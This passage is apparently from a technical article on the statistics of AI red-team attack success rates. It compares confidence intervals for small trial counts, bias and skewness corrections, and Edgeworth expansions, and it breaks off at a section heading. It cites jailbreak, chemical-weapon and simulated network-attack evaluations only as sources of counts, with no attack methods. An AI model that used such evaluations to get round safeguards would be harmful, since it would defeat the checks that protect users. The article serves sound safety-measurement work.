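# Attack success rates estimated from few red-team trials: skewness, bias and the reliability of confidence intervals

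## Attack success rates from a few dozen trials and the intervals put around them

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out whether it will do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. The practice began largely as a search for examples of failure. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), red teamers now routinely report the share of attacks that succeeded and use it to argue that one system is safer than another.

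Attack success rates are often estimated from very few attempts. If one attempt in thirty succeeds, the observed rate is 3.3%, but a true success rate of 1% or 10% could easily produce the same result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates that are plausible given the data, and there are several ways to calculate one. The methods usually give similar intervals when there are thousands of attempts, but they disagree when there is one success in thirty, because the observed rate can take only a few separate values and its distribution is skewed, with a longer tail on one side.

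### What counts as a trial and as a success

A trial is one graded attack attempt. The attack success rate, written *p*, is the probability that one attempt succeeds under a stated attack procedure and grading rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the procedure, scoring rule or threat model alters the rate even if the model does not change.

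The judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model, and its mistakes affect the count of successes. Even careful graders must choose how to count ambiguous cases. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people made 82 attempts to draw harmful output from a language model, with 52 successes, 16 failures and 14 ambiguous cases. The observed success rate is 63% if the ambiguous cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

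It can also be hard to tell where one attempt ends. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that human and automated red teamers receive. Humans mostly judge success after the attack is over, while automated pipelines tend to use scores during the attack to steer the next prompt. Prompts that build on one another are not separate trials. Kaur would count a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if each was shaped by the last reply. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, likewise counts an adaptive attack of several passes as one trial with its own fixed budget.

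Kaur discusses a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts, and on four of them the model gave a response graded as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response, which is closer to what users encounter, is therefore unknown. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

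### Why the trials are few

Skilled attackers are scarce and their work is slow. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart (a jailbreak is one or more prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The twenty participants in the stereotyping study had 45 minutes each and made about four attempts, averaging nearly seven exchanges per attempt. Larger efforts cost money. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers attacked versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini for bounties that were usually 510 dollars for each pairing of a system with a task. Their success rate fell from 36.2% on the original model to 11.7% on a hardened one, and to 7.1% when the hardened model had an output monitor, so better defences also make each success more expensive to obtain.

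Long agent runs also keep the number of trials small. For AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), testers directed Anthropic's model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). AISI later reported six completions in ten for a newer version, and three in ten on a second simulated network. These runs measure skill at attacking rather than resistance to attack, but estimating a success rate from so few trials poses the same statistical problem.

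Grading the results can also be expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the cost of expert labels as a reason specialised tests of language models often have only tens or hundreds of items. They cite a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated 2 million dollars to annotate. They also note that splitting a large benchmark into sub-tasks leaves few items in each. The same happens when a red-team data set is split to give a separate rate for each kind of harm.

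Automated attacks are cheaper, and some organisations run them in large numbers. Their results suggest that attacks on strong models now seldom succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026 it listed 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. By direct calculation, thirty independent attempts would yield two or fewer successes with probability 99% at the first rate and 76% at the second.

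### The binomial model and its two assumptions

Let *n* be the number of trials and *X* the number of successes. The standard model gives the probability of exactly *x* successes as

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

This formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they share one common rate *p*.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not change the chances of success in another. Evaluators can sometimes enforce this. *HAVE* (2026) describes a system for testing software exploits that restores the target machine to the same snapshot before every trial, since a failed exploit can leave a program in a damaged state that affects the next attempt. A language model with no memory between conversations similarly starts each one fresh. Independence can still fail if many prompts share a template and so tend to succeed or fail together.

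The binomial model assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. This can hold even when some attack prompts succeed more often than others, provided each trial draws a fresh prompt at random from a large population. Before the draw, every trial's chance of success is then the population average. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled repeatedly from two Llama 2 chat models, about 20% of single responses succeeded on average, but the rate varied widely between prompts.

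A fixed list of prompts, each tried once, behaves differently. If prompt *i* has rate $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$, the variance of the count is

$$n\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2,$$

which is smaller than the binomial variance whenever the prompts differ. Suppose that 27 prompts never work and three work a third of the time. The average rate is 3.3%, and the standard deviation of the count is 0.82 rather than the binomial 0.98. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute, makes the corresponding distinction for benchmarks. The usual interval around a simple average is valid for performance on the wider population of similar questions, and wider than necessary for performance on the fixed set. An evaluator therefore has to say which of the two rates *p* stands for.

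### The estimate, its standard error and coverage

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of *p* that makes the observed data most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\frac{x}{p}-\frac{n-x}{1-p}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat p=\frac{X}{n}.$$

For one success in thirty trials, the likelihood peaks at a true attack success rate of 3.3%, but the peak is broad. The probability of getting exactly one success is 37% if the true rate is 3.3%, 22% if it is 1%, and 14% if it is 10%.

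If evaluators repeated the whole set of trials many times, the estimates would scatter around *p* with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Since nobody knows *p*, the usual practice is to put the estimate in its place:

$$\widehat{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

This is the standard error, and here it comes to 3.3 percentage points, almost exactly the size of the estimate itself.

A confidence interval is a rule that turns each possible count into a range of rates. Its coverage is the proportion of repeated samples in which that range contains the true rate. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write it as

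$$C_n(p)=\sum_{x=0}^{n} I(x,p)\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x},$$

where $I(x,p)$ is 1 if the interval for *x* successes contains *p*, and 0 otherwise. The nominal level, usually 95%, is the coverage that the method claims. Coverage describes the rule over many uses, so a 95% confidence interval does not give a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside one particular range. And because the sum depends on *p*, a method can live up to its nominal level at one true rate and fall short at another.

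### Why a claim of safety rests on the upper limit

A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% upper limit puts the whole 5% at the top and supports a claim of the form "the attack success rate is no higher than *u*". For a normal distribution, this reduces the multiplier from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a 97.5% upper limit, and quoting it as a 95% limit understates its confidence level.

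Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to rule out high attack success rates, so the upper limit of the interval matters most. If that limit is too low, the evaluator declares the system safer than the data warrant. The lower limit hardly helps with the decision, and one verified success already proves that the rate is above zero.

The need for an upper limit is clearest when no attack succeeds. The estimate is then zero, which nobody should take for the true rate. The exact 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run of *n* failures has probability 5%:

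$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Thirty failed attacks in a row give an upper limit of 9.5%, and the 520 in Kaur's example give 0.57%. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that none of the attacks it ran against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded. How low a success rate such a result can support depends on the number of independent attempts.

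### Four intervals for one success in thirty

The Wald interval treats the estimate as normally distributed and the standard error as known:

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For one success in thirty trials, the 95% Wald interval runs from −3.1% to 9.8%. A negative success rate is impossible, yet with thirty trials the lower limit is negative for any count from one to three. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the negative values but doesn't change the upper limit. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, even though thirty failures don't prove that no attack can work. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question benchmark of tool use, and note that several recent works on evaluating language models recommend or use this interval.

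The Wald method's error comes from its choice of standard error. If the true rate were 10%, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, and an observed rate of 3.3% would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the true rate. The Wald method instead divides the same gap by the 3.3-point standard error estimated from the data, gets 2.0, and excludes 10% from the interval.

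Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 tests each candidate rate with the standard error that the candidate itself implies. The Wilson interval contains every *p* that the test does not reject, and its endpoints solve

$$(\hat p-p)^2=\frac{z^2p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in *p*, with solutions

$$\frac{X+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

For one success in thirty, the estimate is 3.3% and the interval is 0.6% to 16.7%, with a midpoint of 8.6%. Agresti and Coull explain the midpoint as a weighted average of the estimate and 50%; here the estimate has a weight of 89%. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it. It still relies on a normal approximation to the test, which is doubtful when the expected number of successes is around one.

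The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the approximation by working with binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one has probability 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one has probability 2.5%. For one success in thirty the two equations are

$$(1-p)^{30}+30p(1-p)^{29}=0.025\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-p)^{30}=0.025,$$

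with solutions 17.2% and 0.08%. If the two assumptions of the binomial model hold, the coverage of this method never falls below the nominal level. The guarantee has a cost. Counts move in whole steps, so the method often has to err on the wide side, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" for users who do not need strict protection.

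The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian method, so it starts with a distribution of belief about *p* (the prior) and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, with density proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. It gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, with about 6.4% of its probability below a rate of 1%, compared with 1% for a uniform prior. After *X* successes in *n* trials, the updated distribution is Beta(*X* + 1/2, *n* − *X* + 1/2). The interval is the central 95% of this distribution, except that the lower end is set to zero when there are no successes and the upper end to one when there are no failures.

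For one success in thirty trials, the Jeffreys posterior is Beta(1.5, 29.5) and the interval runs from 0.4% to 14.5%, which agrees with Brown and colleagues' table. The Clopper-Pearson limits are also beta quantiles, the lower from Beta(1, 30) and the upper from Beta(2, 29). The parameters of the Jeffreys posterior are halfway between those of these two distributions, so its interval falls inside the Clopper-Pearson one. With so little data, the prior visibly affects the interval. The uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues use in their experiments would give 0.8% to 16.7%.

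The following figures are calculations from these formulas. The one-sided limits use the same methods with the whole 5% at the top.

| Method | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −3.1% to 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Jeffreys | 0.4% to 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.08% to 17.2% | 14.9% |

A developer who had promised an attack success rate below 10% could claim success with the Wald limit but with none of the others. The thirty trials cannot show whether that claim is true, because the true rate is unknown. Using theory, exact calculation and simulation, researchers can set the true rate in advance and work out how often each method's interval misses it. The direction of the misses matters as much as their number, because an interval wholly below the true rate gives false reassurance and one wholly above it raises a false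 alarm. Two methods could both miss 5% of the time, with one always too low and the other always too high.

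## Theory of the estimate: where bias and skewness come from

An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average. Even an unbiased estimate can be skewed, with many small errors on one side of the true value and a few large ones on the other. Either problem can make a confidence interval miss more often in one direction than in the other. By the general formulas for the bias and skewness of maximum likelihood estimates, the observed attack success rate *X*/*n* is unbiased, but it is strongly skewed when successes are rare. Converting the rate to log-odds introduces bias, and dividing the error by its estimated standard error, as the Wald interval requires, reverses the direction of the skewness.

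### The second-order bias of a maximum likelihood estimate

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of a single unknown parameter $\theta$, and let $U(\theta)=\ell'(\theta)$ be its slope, called the score. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the value at which the score equals zero. At the true value of $\theta$, the score varies from sample to sample with mean zero and variance $i=E(U^2)=-E(U')$, the Fisher information, which grows in proportion to the number of trials.

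Expanding the score around the true value gives

$$0=U(\hat\theta)\approx U+(\hat\theta-\theta)\,U'+\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\,U''.$$

If we drop the last term and replace $U'$ with its average, $-i$, the error is simply $\hat\theta-\theta\approx U/i$. Its average is zero, so at this level of approximation there is no bias. To find the bias, we keep the last term, write $U'$ as $-i$ plus a fluctuation, and take averages:

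$$i\,E(\hat\theta-\theta)\approx E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)(U'+i)\big]+\tfrac12E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2U''\big].$$

Substituting $U/i$ for the error on the right-hand side and dividing by $i$ gives the second-order bias,

$$b(\theta)=\frac{E(UU')+\tfrac12E(U'')}{i^2}.$$

$E(UU')$ is positive if samples that push the estimate upwards also tend to have less curved log-likelihoods, because the slope then reaches zero further from the true value. $E(U'')$ is positive if the log-likelihood falls more slowly above its peak than below it. Both terms in the numerator grow in proportion to *n* and the denominator in proportion to *n*², so the bias shrinks as 1/*n*.

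David Cox and Joyce Snell published the general result, for any number of parameters, in 1968. *Bias in parametric estimation* (Kosmidis, 2018) reviews the many corrections that followed and shows the harm bias can do in a model of petrol yields with 12 parameters and only 32 observations. The model's estimated precision was 440. When Kosmidis simulated new data from the fitted model, the precision estimates averaged about 300 too high. This bias led to understated uncertainty, so the intervals for the other parameters were too short.

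### No bias in X/n, but some in its log-odds

For *X* successes in *n* trials the score is $U=(X-np)/\{p(1-p)\}$ and the information is $i=n/\{p(1-p)\}$. The two terms in the numerator of the bias are

$$E(UU')=-\frac{n(1-2p)}{p^2(1-p)^2},\qquad \tfrac12E(U'')=+\frac{n(1-2p)}{p^2(1-p)^2}.$$

The terms cancel, so the second-order bias is zero. In fact, the observed rate has no bias at all, because the average of *X* is exactly *np*, so it needs no bias correction on the probability scale. If an evaluator repeated a thirty-trial red-team exercise many times, the average of the observed rates would approach the true rate.

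The observed success rate is unbiased only if exercises with no successes are included in the average. By direct calculation, 21% of thirty-trial exercises have no successes when the true rate is 5%, and the rest have an average observed rate of 6.4%. At a true rate of 2%, 55% have no successes and the rest average 4.4%. Leaving out the exercises with no successes, for instance because nobody writes up an unsuccessful attack, therefore biases the average upward.

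Bias also appears when the rate moves to another scale. The log-odds of a rate is $\theta=\log\{p/(1-p)\}$, using natural logarithms. Logistic regression, a standard method for comparing success rates across models or types of attack, works on this scale. Here the score is simply $X-np$ and its derivative is $-np(1-p)$, which doesn't vary between samples. That leaves only the $U''$ term, and the bias is

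$$b(\theta)=\frac{2p-1}{2np(1-p)}.$$

With thirty trials and a true rate of 5%, the formula gives a bias of −0.32 in the estimated log-odds, whose true value is −2.94. A bias of that size lowers the odds by 27%. At a true rate of 2%, the formula gives a bias of −0.82.

The bias comes from the curve of the logarithm, which is steeper at lower rates. Going from two successes in thirty to one lowers the log-odds by 0.73, but going from two to three raises it by only 0.44. Equal errors in *X*/*n* therefore become unequal errors in the log-odds, with the downward ones larger. Any curved function of the rate has the same effect, including the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

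The exact average of the log-odds estimate does not exist, because the estimate is minus infinity when *X* is zero, which can happen at any true rate below 100%. The formula assumes that *X* is unlikely to be zero, which is not the case here. Discarding the zeros makes the average finite but leaves it biased. At a true rate of 5%, the remaining estimates average −2.82, which is 0.13 above the true log-odds.

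### The skewness of the estimate

Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The average cubed deviation is also known as the third cumulant. Bowman and Shenton gave a general formula for its leading term in maximum likelihood estimates in 1998, and Gauss Cordeiro and co-authors have worked it out for one family of regression models after another. In the version used by Simas, Cordeiro and Rocha (2010), in *Skewness of maximum likelihood estimators in dispersion models*, the formula for a single parameter becomes

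$$\kappa_3(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{E(U^3)+3E(U'')+6E(UU')}{i^3}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the skewness the estimate inherits from the data. The other two are the quantities that produced the bias, so a lopsided log-likelihood can both shift the estimate and skew it. After division by the cube of the standard deviation, the skewness shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

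For *X*/*n* the last two terms cancel again, and only the skewness of the data remains:

$$\text{skewness of }\hat p=\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

The skewness formula is exact. With thirty trials, the skewness is 0.75 at a true rate of 5% and 1.25 at 2%. Reducing it to 0.75 at 2% would take 83 trials. When *p* is small, the formula is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, so skewness depends mainly on the expected number of successes rather than the number of trials.

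If the true success rate is 5%, thirty trials give no successes 21% of the time, one success 34%, two 26% and three or more 19%. The observed rate is too low in 55% of exercises, but never by more than five percentage points. It is too high in the other 45%, and in 6% it is more than eight points too high. The occasional large overestimates offset the more frequent underestimates, so the observed rate is correct on average.

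On the log-odds scale the leading term of the skewness is

$$-\frac{2(1-2p)}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}},$$

twice as large as for *X*/*n* and in the opposite direction. For thirty trials at 5% it is −1.5. The long tail is now on the low side, where the logarithm stretches small rates apart.

### Two adjustments to the score

The obvious way to correct the log-odds is to estimate its bias and subtract it. One success in thirty trials gives a log-odds of −3.37 and an estimated bias of −0.48, so the corrected value is −2.88, or a rate of 5.3%. With no successes the method fails, because the estimate and its estimated bias are both infinite. *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation* (Zhang, Pradhan and Zhao, 2025) describes the same failure in small drug trials, where the usual estimate may not exist if the dose perfectly separates patients who respond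 from those who don't.

David Firth's method of 1993 avoids the problem by changing the equation that defines the estimate. Adding a small amount *A* to the score moves the solution by about $A/i$, so the choice $A=-i\,b(\theta)$ removes the second-order bias before it arises. For a single parameter the adjusted equation is

$$U(\theta)+\frac{E(U^3)+E(UU')}{2i}=0.$$

On the log-odds scale the added term is $(1-2p)/2$, and the equation becomes

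$$X-np+\tfrac12-p=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p=\frac{X+\frac12}{n+1}.$$

The bias correction amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the data. *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) traces it to papers by Haldane and Anscombe in the 1950s. The corrected estimate of the log-odds is finite for every count of successes, and its bias shrinks as 1/*n*².

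Firth's estimate is also the value that maximises the likelihood multiplied by the Jeffreys prior on the log-odds scale, and it equals the mean of the Jeffreys posterior for *p*. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) proved that this kind of penalty gives finite estimates in a broad class of models for success counts and pulls the estimated probabilities towards one another.

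Median bias reduction has a different aim. Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2017), in *Median bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates*, look for an estimate that is equally likely to fall above or below the true value. For a mildly skewed continuous variable, the median lies below the mean by about one-sixth of the skewness, measured in standard deviations. The score has mean zero, standard deviation $\sqrt i$ and skewness $E(U^3)/i^{3/2}$, so its median is about $-E(U^3)/(6i)$. Subtracting this median from the score gives

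$$U(\theta)+\frac{E(U^3)}{6i}=0.$$

For the binomial the added term is $(1-2p)/6$, one-third of Firth's, and

$$\tilde p=\frac{X+\frac16}{n+\frac13}.$$

The table shows what the two adjustments do to small counts.

| Successes in 30 trials | *X*/*n* | Median bias reduction | Firth's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.55% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% |

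The estimates disagree because skewness separates the mean from the median. If $\gamma$ is the skewness of *X*/*n*, then on the log-odds scale the mean of the unadjusted estimate is about $\gamma/2$ standard deviations too low, while its median is only about $\gamma/6$ standard deviations too low. Firth's method corrects the bias in the mean, and median bias reduction corrects the bias in the median. Neither adjustment uses information about the attacks beyond *X* and *n*.

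### Why the choice of scale matters

The result of Firth's adjustment depends on the scale used. On the probability scale, *X*/*n* is already unbiased, so the method leaves it unchanged and gives 0% for no successes in thirty trials. The 1.6% comes from correcting bias in the log-odds. According to Kenne Pagui and colleagues, an earlier paper by Kosmidis and Firth suggested making the correction on a scale where the estimate is closer to normal, such as log-odds for probabilities. The skewness formulas give little support for that reason when estimating a single rare rate, since the log-odds estimate is more skewed than *X*/*n*. A better reason to use log-odds is that the evaluator intends to compare odds.

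Median bias reduction gives the same answer on every scale. If half of the estimates fall below the true rate, then half of their log-odds fall below the true log-odds. Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Focused median bias reduction*, derive a correction that can be applied directly to any quantity of interest:

$$\tilde\psi=\hat\psi-\text{bias}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\,\kappa_2},$$

where $\kappa_2$ and $\kappa_3$ are the variance and third cumulant of the original estimate $\hat\psi$. For *X*/*n* the bias is zero and the last term is $(1-2p)/(6n)$. Putting in the observed rate gives 0.56% for no successes in thirty, almost the same as solving the adjusted equation. So the median correction moves an estimate that has no bias at all, purely because of its skewness.

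An evaluator might compare two models by subtracting one log-odds from the other. Kosmidis, Kenne Pagui and Sartori (2018), in *Mean and median bias reduction in generalized linear models*, point out that Firth's correction carries over to such differences, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. This doesn't generally hold for medians, so the difference between two median-corrected log-odds may not be median-corrected.

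### What the adjustments achieve with few successes

In regression models both methods work roughly as intended. Kenne Pagui and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets based on a study of 79 cancer patients, with the true value of one coefficient set to 2. Firth's estimate of that coefficient had an average error of 0.02 and was too low in 53.1% of the data sets. The median-corrected estimate had a larger average error, 0.16, but was too low in 49.7%. Ordinary maximum likelihood gave an infinite estimate in 684 of the data sets.

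Kosmidis (2009) used exact enumeration to study logistic regression with five groups of eight trials. The ordinary estimate of a slope of 1.5 had an average error of 0.20, even after excluding the 1.7% of cases with infinite estimates. Firth's adjustment reduced the error to 0.01. However, the success probabilities in the five groups ranged from 2% to 88%, so these were not rare-event data.

Firth's adjustment works less well for a single low attack success rate. At a true rate of 5% and thirty trials, the adjusted log-odds average −2.89 by direct calculation, only 0.06 above the true value. At 2%, they average 0.37 too high. The lowest possible adjusted estimate, at zero successes, is −4.11, only 0.22 below the true log-odds of −3.89, so the underestimates are too small to offset the overestimates. In theory, the remaining bias shrinks quickly as *n* grows, but it is not guaranteed to be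 small when fewer than one success is expected.

The adjustment also creates bias on the probability scale. Firth's estimates average 6.5% when the true rate is 5%, and 3.5% when it is 2%. Kosmidis warns in a review that reducing bias can increase an estimate's total error, and that happens here. At a true rate of 2%, the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that includes bias, is 2.6 percentage points for *X*/*n* and 2.9 points for Firth's estimate.

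*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2017) shows how this affects data divided into groups. In its example, 5 of 100 people in one group have an event, and 1 of 5 in another. Firth's method raises the estimates from 5% to 5.4% in the large group and from 20% to 25% in the small one. This makes the average predicted rate 11.6% higher than the observed rate. The problem grows with the number of groups because the method adds half a success to each.

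A red-team data set split by type of harm would have the same problem. Suppose thirty attacks cover three types of harm, with ten attempts at each and one success in total. Estimating a separate rate for each type with Firth's method gives an average of 7.6%, compared with 4.8% for the pooled data and 3.3% observed. If all three types share one rate, the proper adjustment divides the half-success between them and the estimate stays at 4.8%. As Kosmidis (2009) notes, adding a fixed constant to every group lacks this consistency. Puhr and colleagues propose two modified methods that keep the average prediction equal to the observed rate. When there is only one rate to estimate, that requirement makes the estimate *X*/*n* again.

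Median bias reduction is limited instead by its derivation, which assumes continuous data. It can work very well when that assumption holds. Benussi and colleagues simulated estimates of a squared distance from samples of 128 observations in ten dimensions. The ordinary estimate was too low 24.7% of the time and the corrected one 52.3%, against a target of 50%. For counts, the expansions behind the method contain extra terms that oscillate as *n* and *p* change, and both median-correction papers omit them.

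With thirty trials, the neglected terms are large. At a true rate of 3.5%, *X*/*n* is too low when there are zero or one successes, which happens with probability 72%. Median bias reduction raises the estimate for one success to 3.8%, just above the true rate, so the corrected estimate is too low only when there are no successes, which happens with probability 34%. At a true rate of 5%, both estimates are too low with probability 55%. Because the estimate can take only a few values, no adjustment can make it equally likely to be too high or too low at every true rate.

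The correction is least accurate when the count is the lowest or highest possible. Kenne Pagui and colleagues compared it with an exact median-based estimate in a hypothetical trial of thirty patients. For the second-highest possible count, the exact log-odds ratio was 2.85 and the corrected one was 2.78, but for the highest count they were 3.43 and 4.97. For zero successful attacks in thirty, the exact method would give a success rate of 2.3%, because at that rate thirty straight failures have a probability of one half. The approximate correction gives 0.55%.

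Zero successes can therefore lead to a reported rate of 0%, 0.55%, 1.6% or 2.3%, depending on the purpose of the estimate. All are far below the 9.5% upper limit for the same data. For a single attack success rate, there is little reason to replace *X*/*n* if the counts are reported with it. Firth's adjustment is more useful when an analysis must use log-odds and some counts are zero.

### Why the studentized estimate leans the other way

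Confidence intervals depend on how large the error is compared with its standard error. The studentized estimate makes this comparison using the standard error calculated from the same data:

$$T=\frac{\hat p-p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}}.$$

The Wald interval treats *T* as standard normal. *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) shows that the interval's coverage is persistently poor. When *p* is below one half, *X*/*n* is unbiased and has a long upper tail, but *T* has a negative mean and a long lower tail.

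Suppose the true rate is 25% and there are thirty trials, so the expected number of successes is 7.5. Counts of 2 and 13 are both 2.3 true standard deviations from this value. But the estimated standard error is smaller for the low count, so the low estimate looks more precise than the high one. Dividing by the estimated standard errors gives studentized values of −4.0 and +2.0.

The size of the effect follows from a short expansion. Let *Z* be the error divided by its true standard deviation. To first order, the estimated standard error is the true one multiplied by $1+\gamma Z/2$, where $\gamma$ is again the skewness of *X*/*n*. Dividing by it gives

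$$T\approx Z-\frac{\gamma}{2}Z^2.$$

The second term is never positive when *p* is below one half. It pulls in the upper tail, stretches the lower one and moves the mean down by $\gamma/2$. The leading term of the mean is therefore

$$E(T)\approx\frac{p-\frac12}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

*Z* contributes $\gamma$ to the third cumulant and the squared term contributes $-3\gamma$, so the skewness is about $-2\gamma$. The log-odds estimate, measured in its own standard deviations, has the same expansion to this order, which is why its skewness also changed sign and doubled in size.

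These leading terms understate the bias and skewness in small samples. For thirty trials at a true rate of 25%, they give a mean of −0.11 and a skewness of −0.42. Direct calculation, leaving out the very unlikely counts of 0 and 30, gives a mean of −0.13, a skewness of −0.80, a variance of about 1.3 and a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 5.3. A standard normal variable has a mean and skewness of zero, a variance of one and a kurtosis of three.

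At the rates typical of red-team results, the lower tail of the studentized estimate can consist of a single outcome, zero successes. When the true rate is 5%, one success in thirty trials gives a studentized value of only −0.5. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the studentized value is minus infinity. This happens in 21% of exercises, and each time the Wald upper limit is zero, which is below the true rate.

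## Theory of the interval: how skewness and whole-number counts cause misses

A 95% Wald interval generally doesn't contain the true attack success rate exactly 95% of the time, because the studentized estimate doesn't follow a normal distribution. This is partly because the distribution is skewed and partly because the number of successful attacks is always a whole number. An Edgeworth expansion, which adds correction terms to the normal approximation, separates the two effects. Skewness mainly affects one-sided limits, including the upper limits used to support claims of safety. The expansion also gives formulas for correcting those limits, but the formulas become unreliable when the expected number of successes is about one.

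### The normal curve with two corrections

Let *Z* again be the error of the estimate divided by its true standard deviation. The normal approximation gives the probability that *Z* is at most *z* as $\Phi(z)$, the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z*. The one-term Edgeworth expansion for the binomial is

$$P(Z\le z)\approx\Phi(z)+\left[\left(\tfrac12-g\right)+\frac{(1-2p)(1-z^2)}{6}\right]\frac{\phi(z)}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

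Here $\phi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at *z*, and *g* is the fractional part of $np+z\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, the count that corresponds to *z*. If that count is 3.6, *g* is 0.6. The term containing *g* is the rounding error, and the other term is the skewness error. Both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the omitted terms shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Bobkov and Ulyanov give the same skewness correction for sums of independent variables in general.

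Suppose the true attack success rate is 5% and there are thirty trials. The exact probability of five or more successes is 1.6%. A normal approximation with the boundary at 4.5, halfway between four and five, gives 0.6%. At that boundary *g* is one half, so the rounding term is zero. The skewness term adds 1.1 percentage points, bringing the estimate to 1.7%.

### Rounding error

The probability $P(Z\le z)$ is constant while *z* lies between the values for two adjacent counts, and it jumps at each of those values. The normal curve rises smoothly through these steps, so it is too high just before each jump and too low just after. The rounding term describes this sawtooth-shaped difference. For thirty trials at a true rate of 5%, it can change the error rate of a one-sided 95% limit by up to 4.3 percentage points in either direction.

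The sawtooth explains a strange result that Brown and colleagues reported for the Wald interval. When the true rate is 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% interval climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and falls to 79.2% at 592. By direct calculation, the upper limit for a single success is 0.5006% with 591 trials and 0.4997% with 592. The extra trial moves the limit below the true rate, so the interval for one success, an outcome with a probability of 15%, no longer contains the true rate. Coverage drops again at 954 trials, when the upper limit for two successes falls below the true rate, and at 1,279, when the limit for three does.

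Brown and colleagues note that every method has noticeable oscillations of this kind unless it deliberately adds randomness. But rounding errors tend to average out over a range of true rates. Kolassa and McCullagh (1990) showed in *Edgeworth Series for Lattice Distributions* that, under suitable limiting conditions, the part lost in rounding a continuous variable is approximately uniformly distributed. If *g* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\tfrac12-g$ averages zero. Skewness error does not tend to average out in this way, because it has the same sign for every true rate below one half.

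### Why skewness errors cancel in two-sided intervals

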